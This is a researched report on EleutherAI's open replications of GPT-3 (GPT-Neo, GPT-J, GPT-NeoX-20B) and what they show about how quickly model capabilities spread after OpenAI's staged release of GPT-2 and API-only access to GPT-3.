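# EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J as a precedent for how fast AI capabilities spread

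## GPT-2's staged release and GPT-3's closed access, 2019 to 2020

EleutherAI is a volunteer research group formed in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but kept on its own servers. In 2021 the group released its first models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, for anyone to download. They are now often cited in AI policy debates as evidence that withholding a model gains little time, because outsiders soon match it. How well they support this depends on which GPT-3 model they are compared with. GPT-J matched a small member of the GPT-3 family about a year after the paper. Nobody openly matched the largest, with 175 billion parameters, until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

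Before deciding what to do with GPT-3, OpenAI had tried holding back an earlier model, GPT-2, and had seen students copy it within months.

### What a developer withholds

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It can write whole passages by repeatedly adding the predicted word to the text and predicting the next one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. The trained values are called the model's weights. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and the effort of making it by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

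AI researchers usually publish a paper about a new model and often put the code and weights online with it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, treats a trained model as the product of code, data and compute. A paper discloses the design and perhaps the code, but a reader who wants the model must still collect the data, find the compute and work out many details the paper omits. The weights are the result of all that work, and one OpenAI employee described models to Shevlane as "compressed compute". Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model immediately, and its maker cannot take them back.

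So a developer that publishes the paper and withholds the weights delays the spread of the model's capabilities but keeps little secret. The length of the delay depends on who else can train a similar model and whether they share it.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Alongside the announcement, OpenAI released a paper and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonations, spam and phishing messages.

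In May OpenAI named the policy "staged release". It would publish the family of models gradually and, between releases, study how people used each one. The 355-million-parameter version came out that month, the 774-million version on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. (The earliest announcements give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) In the meantime, four outside research groups could study the larger versions under contract.

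Preventing misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the company also wanted to start changing the field's publication habits while the stakes were low, because those habits might matter a great deal in five years. Cameron and others had also noticed that Google was working on long-form text generation, and they wanted to shape the discussion before Google released something in the usual way.

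OpenAI did not expect secrecy to hold. In its February announcement, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit the number of such groups at first and allow more time for debate. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size model, and some were holding back on purpose. Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs followed the same schedule, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger.

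In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code written for this and no actual cases. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, specialised set of texts) to write propaganda. They tested this with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. At Cornell University, another partner, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

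The finding of no misuse is weak evidence about the full model, since the public had only the smaller ones for most of those nine months. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. In a later comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI wrote that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI also published because models like GPT-2 had already become common.

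### Two student replications

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account, he estimated that the project had taken 200 hours of his time and €600 to €800. He had never before worked with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, or with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google gave him the compute, which he valued at about $43,000, for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. When he ran short and told the programme's team, they usually gave him more.

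Leahy's copy performed much worse than GPT-2. His *Addendum* compares the two models on three standard tests of perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, and he doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had gathered his own data, guessed at settings that the GPT-2 paper omitted and used a different training algorithm because the original would not fit in memory. He had also let training and test data mix, which at first hid the model's poor performance from him. The problems were probably fixable. Rowan Zellers, who led a similar project at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data and another month.

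Leahy had at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. An hour's call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of its researchers softened that view and taught him more about possible misuse, but he still leaned towards release. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that much more powerful systems were coming, and their makers would need to be able to pause over a release without others ridiculing them or rushing to overtake them. Leahy did not want to be the famous first case of someone breaking that norm, so he withheld the model. The *Addendum* adds a practical reason, which is that even a weak model might give somebody a cheaper starting point for training a good one.

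The episode is limited evidence that persuasion can restrain people who copy models, because Leahy knew by then that nobody had much reason to want the model he was giving up.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy of the full GPT-2 on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI noted that no model of that size was public. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy assumed GPT-2 was hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience of language modelling had shown otherwise. They thought release would help those defending against misuse, because many others could also replicate GPT-2 and such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Their model's perplexity scores were generally a little worse than those of the full GPT-2 and better than those of the 774-million-parameter version.

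Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded where Leahy had failed partly because they had more existing work to reuse. Zellers's team had built Grover, a GPT-2-like model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. The team at first held back the largest version of Grover but published its training code in May. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted that code and kept most of its settings. Withholding training code only partly protects a lab if another lab publishes an equivalent.

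Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that one training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 worth of free Google compute on ten models, the first of which proved the best. He also thought that someone willing to wait a month or more for training could do it for under $10,000. These figures are compatible because the project total includes the mistakes of a first attempt, and a copyist who knows in advance what works has to pay for only one run.

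Neither student could have paid such sums, but they didn't have to. Gokaslan said this was because Google wanted papers that showed off its TPUs, at a time when training such a model on Nvidia's competing chips took much more programming. Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, though, to avoid the attention that Leahy had drawn. Nvidia had a similar interest in making large models easy to train on its hardware. In August 2019 it published the code, but not the weights, for Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model in the style of GPT-2.

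Staged release could therefore work only if everyone who could persuade a cloud provider to give them computing time cooperated with OpenAI. OpenAI had some influence over other companies, which have managers, lawyers and press officers. It had much less over universities, and AI research is spread across many institutions. The papers at one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. The Brown students had emailed some of the GPT-2 paper's authors for technical advice and received no answer, and they never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy team. In September the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model, also without consulting OpenAI.

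Shevlane calls the outcome a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2. The Brown release came after six months. The lower figure presumably accounts for Grover. From late May, Zellers was sending its largest version to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching for their names online.

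### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. It described models of several sizes. The largest, the full GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. The architecture had changed little, but the model could do a wider range of tasks. Given a few examples of a task in its input, such as pairs of English and French words, it would often continue correctly without further training. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months and had made it long and dull in the hope of attracting less attention.

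OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights instead of releasing them in stages as it had with GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened an API, a service that lets customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. The API began as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Writers on AI governance use the term structured access for this kind of arrangement, in which people can use a model without having a copy of it.

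One reason OpenAI gave for offering GPT-3 only through an API was that sales would help pay for its research. Another was control. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the company promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalisation, and called an API "inherently safer" than an open model, where nobody can adjust access after release. Under staged release, OpenAI could only decide whether to publish each version. With the API, its staff could review an application before launch, scan the text going in and out, and change the rules as they learned. In April 2021, for instance, OpenAI found through its monitoring that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained that the filter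 also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

Offering a model through an API keeps its weights private but shows the public what it can do. Web searches for GPT-3 peaked nearly two months after the paper, in the second half of July 2020, when early users began to post examples of the model writing working software. EleutherAI formed that same month.

### The compute moat

All of these controls depend on nobody offering an equivalent model for download, and GPT-2 had given little reason to be confident that nobody would. The argument that GPT-3 would be different rested on its scale. Shevlane calls this argument the "compute moat": when training a model takes more compute than most actors can get, the few developers who can train it are better placed to govern its use. Shevlane presents this as an interpretation of OpenAI's conduct and says it may have begun as a business plan.

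Estimates that Shevlane cites put training compute at 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, about 124 times as much. Multiplying the $25,000 to $50,000 cost of a GPT-2 run in 2019 by that factor, and ignoring any fall in prices, gives roughly $3 million to $6 million for GPT-3. A second OpenAI employee, called Robin in the thesis, also put the cost of GPT-3 in the millions.

Training GPT-3 was technically difficult as well as expensive. GPT-2 generally fitted on a single graphics chip, and Leahy remembered the work as plugging parts together. GPT-3 had to be split across many machines that were kept working in step, which Leahy said he could not have done alone. He estimated that even running the finished weights would have required hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware. These hardware demands made the API the easiest way for almost everyone to use GPT-3, and probably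 reduced the pressure on OpenAI to publish it.

GPT-3's design was no obstacle to copying it, because it closely resembled a model that several groups had already copied. Its data took some expertise to assemble but was not especially hard to get, so compute was nearly the only barrier. Robin contrasted GPT-3 with AlphaFold, the protein-structure system from Google's DeepMind, which depended more on algorithms that outsiders did not have.

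People inside OpenAI did not expect its moat to last. Cameron called it "tiny" and gave it "a year, at best". Robin worried that an open version would undercut OpenAI's rules, particularly among the least scrupulous users. He thought the moat might widen in five or ten years if training runs came to cost billions, too much for any cloud provider to supply one as a favour.

Closed access could also fail even if compute stayed expensive. Shevlane points out that other developers could train comparable models without undermining OpenAI's restrictions, but only if they all restricted access too. A single rich company that published its weights would be enough to end the arrangement. For a time, none did. AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere sold access to their models under rules much like OpenAI's, while DeepMind, Huawei, and Microsoft with Nvidia kept theirs private. In February 2022,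 about two years after OpenAI had trained the full GPT-3, Shevlane could still find no open version of it.

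## How EleutherAI built its models and how close they came to GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In the summer of 2020 Connor Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had turned out poorly the year before, half-jokingly suggested in a group on Discord, a chat service, that somebody should replicate GPT-3. Another member replied "this but unironically". In July Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened a separate Discord server for the project. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the group had not expected to get very far. But Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and the pandemic had left everyone with time to spare.

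Anyone could join the server, and nobody was paid. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. Laurence Golding, a web developer, followed a link from Reddit and spent the next month collecting and cleaning text.

These volunteers could build on work OpenAI had published. The GPT-3 paper described the architecture and gave settings for models of several sizes. OpenAI had also released its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. But the volunteers had to find the training data, training code and compute themselves.

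### The Pile

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia, but it did not release this text or describe it fully. EleutherAI's members looked at a sample of the obvious substitute, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008. They were appalled by the quality and spent months building their own dataset. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) presented the result on New Year's Day 2021. The dataset contained 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, almost all of it in English.

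The largest source is still Common Crawl, at 227 GiB. The volunteers extracted the text from the raw web pages with a better tool instead of using the archive's ready-made plain text. They added medical papers, scientific preprints, computer code, court opinions, patents, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, YouTube subtitles, chat logs and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They included code because GPT-3 could write some even though OpenAI had not deliberately collected any, and they hoped a model trained on code would do better.

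Others had already collected some of the data. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students who replicated GPT-2, had also imitated its training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and EleutherAI extended that collection. Books3, which makes up 101 GiB of the Pile, came from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site.

The volunteers repeated the better sources in the training data, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. One full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, the medical papers twice and Common Crawl once, which expands the 825 GiB to 1,254 GiB of training text.

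To test the dataset, Gao and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile predicted text from all 22 of the Pile's sources better than the other two did, as expected, since it had trained on other text from those sources. It also did better on separate tests.

The Pile was therefore a substitute for GPT-3's training data, not a copy. This limits every later comparison between the two families of models, because a difference in scores may come from the data rather than from how well the volunteers followed OpenAI's method.

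### Two donors of compute

Google supplied the first compute through its TPU Research Cloud, the programme that had supported the student copies of GPT-2. The volunteers wrote their training code in Mesh TensorFlow, a little-used Google library for splitting a model across many chips, and struggled with its documentation. They told VentureBeat in early 2021 that training a model the size of the full GPT-3 would take more than two years, even with Google's generous allotment.

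By then they had a second donor, CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power. It had approached them in late 2020 and offered enough graphics chips (GPUs) for a model on the scale of GPT-3. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leading members, explained the terms on the server in a message that EleutherAI later reprinted. No money would change hands, but the group would thank CoreWeave loudly, try to compress the finished model into a smaller one that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

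CoreWeave planned to host the model for paying customers, according to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*. Leahy also told Shevlane that CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers, so the volunteers would test its hardware and find out what such training required before the company bought more. Like Google, CoreWeave supplied compute in return for a demonstration. EleutherAI's access to compute therefore depended on how worthwhile its donors found such demonstrations.

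### GPT-Neo

While they waited for CoreWeave's chips, the volunteers used the TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the same sizes as two versions of GPT-3. The group regarded its models as practice runs and left them in storage for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The response surprised the group, and by July people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face.

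GPT-Neo performed worse than GPT-3 models of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the larger GPT-Neo model scored 55.8 per cent. OpenAI had reported 62.8 per cent for its GPT-3 model of the same size, 2.7 billion parameters, and 54.7 per cent for its 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-Neo roughly matched a model half its size, despite using nearly three times as much training compute. The published recipe and a large dataset were not enough for EleutherAI to reproduce OpenAI's results on its first attempt.

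### GPT-J

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was largely the work of two people. Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments, while Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the project and chose the model's configuration. They released it in early June 2021, about a year after the GPT-3 paper. (The web address of the release post contains the date 4 June, while Wikipedia's *GPT-J* gives 9 June.)

In the release post, Komatsuzaki wrote that the design closely followed that of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block lets the model combine information from different tokens, and the feedforward block processes each token separately. In GPT-3, the feedforward block works on what the attention block has produced. Wang and Komatsuzaki instead gave both blocks the same input and added the results. Leaving out a normalisation step, a layer with input x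 computes

x + Attention(x) + Feedforward(x).

Running the blocks in parallel was meant to speed up training. When a developer splits a model across many chips, the chips must combine their partial results after each block, and the parallel design lets them do this once per layer instead of twice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that this raised training speed by 15 per cent in Wang's code, with little difference in learning during early training.

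The other main change was in how the model encodes word order. GPT-3 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. GPT-J uses rotary position encoding, which rotates part of each token's vector (the list of numbers representing it) by angles proportional to the token's position. When the attention block compares tokens at positions m and n, only the difference between their angles matters, so the effect of position depends on the distance n − m. Komatsuzaki credited this change with slightly better performance.

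Wang and Komatsuzaki trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, using a v3-256 pod, a cluster of TPUs. At their reported speed of 151,000 tokens per second, this would take 31 days without a break, and the run took roughly five weeks. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had trained no faster on the same hardware, although it was less than half the size. Most of the improvement in efficiency came from new code written in JAX, another Google library, which was much easier to use than Mesh TensorFlow.

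Google again donated the compute without publicising it. Jack Clark (2021), OpenAI's former policy head, wrote in *Import AI 253* that he found it "quite mysterious" that Google was helping to replicate such models without really acknowledging it, and asked whether Google wanted them to spread across the internet. Gokaslan said the earlier donations advertised Google's chips, which probably explains this one too.

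GPT-J was also small enough to spread easily, unlike the full GPT-3. Komatsuzaki told a user that it would run on any hardware with a little over 12 gigabytes of memory, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*.

### How close GPT-J came

A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-J this gives

6 × (6.05 × 10⁹) × (402 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

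Training the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-J. The pod that trained GPT-J would have needed about two years to train it at the same pace, which fits the group's estimate of what it could train with the computing Google allotted. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than GPT-J.

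EleutherAI's model card *GPT-J 6B*, a description published with the weights, compares the models by the percentage of correct answers they give on four tests. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. In Winogrande, it works out which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to. In PIQA, it chooses which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, and in HellaSwag, it chooses among four possible continuations of a passage.

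| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Curie | not published | 69.3 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| Full GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

GPT-J is within 1.5 points of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every test, and slightly ahead on Winogrande. It is 4.5 to 12.8 points behind the full GPT-3. The gap is widest on HellaSwag, where GPT-J gets about 34 per cent of the questions wrong and the full GPT-3 about 21 per cent.

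Curie was one of four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold through its API, so GPT-J matched a model that customers were paying for. OpenAI never published Curie's size. In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues assumed it had 13 billion parameters, but EleutherAI later settled on 6.7 billion.

According to the model card, the scores may not be directly comparable. OpenAI supplied the figures for the 6.7-billion-parameter and full GPT-3, while EleutherAI tested GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Curie with its own software, and small differences in how testers present a question can change the result. The comparison with Curie is therefore more reliable. EleutherAI later saw how large such effects could be when it tried two ways of scoring MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores were higher when it checked which full answer a model gave the highest probability, instead of which letter from "a" to "d",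 and the gain was about as large as that from going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

The models may also have seen some of the test questions in training. OpenAI had failed to remove certain test sets from GPT-3's data, and EleutherAI had not checked the Pile for any test sets. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap between GPT-J and the full GPT-3, because the full model leads on all four tests and EleutherAI's own runs of OpenAI's largest API model gave nearly the same scores as OpenAI's paper.

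The scores in the table are all for questions asked without examples, so they don't measure the ability GPT-3 was best known for, learning a task from a few examples in its input. Black and colleagues later found that GPT-J scored about five percentage points higher on average when given five examples, but they could not afford to run the same tests on GPT-3 through the API.

### GPT-NeoX-20B

The volunteers' existing code ran on TPUs, so they needed new code to train the model that CoreWeave had offered to support with its GPUs. They built the code on two published tools for training large models, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and by July 2021 they believed it could handle 175 billion parameters. But a worldwide GPU shortage delayed CoreWeave's cluster until that autumn, and the volunteers then used the cluster to train a model with 20 billion parameters.

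Black and colleagues could not feasibly test different settings at this scale, so they based theirs on OpenAI's. They used the same batch size (the amount of text the model reads between adjustments) as the full GPT-3. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. The architecture was nearly identical to GPT-J's. Their new tokenizer, trained on the Pile, handled computer code more efficiently.

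Much of the remaining work was engineering. The group spent two weeks getting the cluster's high-speed network to perform well. It wanted to keep copies of the model from throughout training but had not set aside enough storage, and the run crashed more than once because somebody forgot to move old copies elsewhere. A coding mistake also gave each layer two normalisation steps instead of the one shared step in the design. The volunteers noticed the mistake too late to restart training, but small experiments later suggested it made no difference.

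EleutherAI had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, but it was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so they kept training it until late January. EleutherAI puts the total at 400 billion training tokens, while the settings in the paper imply about 472 billion. By the same rule as before, these totals give 5 to 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixth of the compute for the full GPT-3.

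EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B on 9 February 2022, a week after CoreWeave and a partner company began selling access to the model. It was then the largest English language model that anyone could freely download. The best open model before it was Facebook's FairSeq 13B. In 32 comparisons, GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four and about the same on six. It was still weaker overall than the full GPT-3, 20 months after the GPT-3 paper.

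### Why the group stopped at 20 billion parameters

In early 2021 Leahy told The Batch that an open model matching the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could be finished as early as August, but EleutherAI never trained one.

Hardware was the first obstacle to training a model the size of GPT-3. The cluster for GPT-NeoX-20B had 96 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which performed about 117 trillion operations per second during training. At that rate, training the full GPT-3 would have taken more than ten months, even if nothing went wrong and the larger model ran as efficiently. To cut this to a few months, CoreWeave would have had to provide several times as many chips when it was having trouble getting the first 96. Leahy had told VentureBeat that sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors.

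The second was labour. Leahy wrote on the server that the delays came from a severe hardware shortage and from everyone having a day job. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers often lost interest, delivered late or delivered nothing. Unreliable help mattered less for GPT-J, which two people could manage, than for a long training run on a new cluster that needed constant attention. Leahy concluded that people will not do boring work unless somebody pays them.

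Success also made the volunteers employable. In its account of 2022, EleutherAI says it was in effect teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. After the February release, Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, whose GPT-3 they had been trying to replicate. Biderman became heavily involved in BigScience, a separate project to train a large open model. From April to July, so little happened on the server that the remaining members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

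By then EleutherAI also had less reason to continue. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and by the end of the year GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest freely available model. EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers could not otherwise get them. Now that others were publishing them, it turned to the research it had wanted them for: how such models learn and how to make them safe.

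## The case for releasing the models and how it held up, 2021 to 2022

In June 2021, the month it released GPT-J, EleutherAI responded to safety concerns about its project in a short essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* EleutherAI said it was "by now quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. It argued that OpenAI had already done nearly all the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, that safety researchers needed models whose internals they could study, and that withholding models would not protect public debate from machine-written text.

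EleutherAI was unwilling to release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It thought a model like GPT-3 was safe to release partly because GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe. The argument therefore relies on another developer trying each new scale first.

### How long OpenAI's lead lasted

EleutherAI claimed that the paper had done more than 99 per cent of the damage. It gave no calculation, so the figure probably means "nearly all". It reasoned that the paper had shown how simple such a model was to build, and that anyone with enough money could now scale up the same design. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors to cause over 99 per cent of the harm, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It wrote that if volunteers with donated compute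 could build such a model in their free time, "then just about anyone can".

It added that OpenAI had estimated its lead over replications at about six months at best, but gave no source. The closest published remark comes from an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, attended by researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants suggested developers might have only a six- to nine-month advantage before others could reproduce their results. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so this may not have been OpenAI's view, and EleutherAI may have had another source in mind. Cameron, the OpenAI employee in Shevlane's thesis, had expected a year at most.

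Ben Cottier checked such guesses against what happened. His study, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine models, including GPT-3, and draws on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text in the same way as GPT-3, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine qualified, but GPT-NeoX-20B did not. GPT-J, which was trained with about a seventh of the required compute, was not among the nine.

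| Model | Developer | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could get the weights | Compared with the full GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 7 (end of training) | DeepMind only | Better |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 12 | Anyone | Much weaker |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 | Anyone | Weaker |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 23 | Researchers, on request | Close on standard tests |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 25 | Anyone | Weaker overall |

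The workshop's guess was about right for the best-equipped rival, DeepMind, which finished training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2020. DeepMind did not publish a paper on Gopher for another year, and it did not release the weights. Counting from the GPT-3 paper understates how far behind DeepMind was, because OpenAI had finished training the model earlier. Cottier guessed, with low confidence, that training ended in October 2019, which would put DeepMind about 14 months behind.

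To show that well-funded actors were catching up, EleutherAI listed six other models. Only one of them, HyperCLOVA, meets Cottier's definition. The South Korean company Naver announced it in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, and did not release the weights. Two others, from Nvidia and Microsoft, predated that paper and were much smaller than the full GPT-3. Huawei's PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters but too little training. Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0 had enormous numbers of parameters but used only a fraction of them for each token.

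Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. It was the first explicit attempt to replicate the full GPT-3 to come close to succeeding. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people would be eligible. On the 14 tests for which both developers had reported results, OPT-175B was on average about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3, the largest gap Cottier allowed for a model to count as a replication. Practitioners complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Cottier replied that if he were starting the study again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a success. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

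So 23 months is the shortest defensible estimate of how long an open model took to match the full GPT-3. A stricter reader might choose 26 months, counting to August 2022, when Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.AI publicised GLM-130B. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3, but its developers also required people to apply for the weights. As of mid-November 2022, he was 90 per cent confident that nobody could simply download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

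### What the paper gave away

Cottier's findings on Google and DeepMind support EleutherAI's argument. Both had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improved with size. Cottier's best guess was that learning of GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, though he thought anything from one to 18 months was plausible. He could not tell whether the speedup came from the paper, the publicity that followed or inside knowledge.

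Everyone else had a harder time, and Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million in compute, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lay between $5 million and $33 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, he put the total at $49 million. Two years later, Meta paid much less for OPT-175B, about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all. Much of the fall came from newer Nvidia chips, and Meta also seems to have used more of its chips' capacity. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000.

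For the full GPT-3, "just about anyone can" was wrong, because even at the lower price few had both the money and the expertise to train such a model. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that in the two years after the paper every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company with machine-learning expertise and more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state. EleutherAI's experience fits this, since it stopped at 20 billion parameters largely because it lacked chips. Sid Black, one of its founders, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this overconfident, though he put the chance above 20 per cent.

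Developers can publish much besides weights, and Cottier tried to estimate how much each kind of information helps others replicate a model. Knowing OpenAI's training settings would save someone replicating GPT-3 about 8 per cent of the total compute cost. It shortened the work on GPT-NeoX-20B by two weeks according to one passage and a month according to another. He thought the lack of published training code had delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers. The lack of a large enough public dataset, and of code for making one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks.

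These savings can add up. In what Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade", developers publish datasets, software tools, small models and details of their methods, and each release helps others build something close to a model that remains closed. EleutherAI benefited from this process and contributed to it. It built GPT-NeoX-20B with tools published by Nvidia and Microsoft, and Meta then included part of the Pile in the training data for OPT-175B. Cottier thought the Pile might have saved Meta more than a week, but he was unsure because borrowed data can cause more trouble than it saves. According to EleutherAI's history, some of its members also worked on BLOOM. BigScience trained that model on a French public supercomputer, with about €3 million of support from French research agencies.

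A week or two is small compared with 23 months, so EleutherAI probably did little to speed up Meta. Its releases mattered more to people who could never have trained a model themselves. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model once they had the weights, and that someone could generate 150 million words with BLOOM for about $240 of compute. EleutherAI's first argument therefore depends on who the most dangerous actors are. Withholding weights would not stop a government or a large company for long, but it might well stop a small group without millions of dollars. EleutherAI offered no evidence that such groups were a negligible part of the danger.

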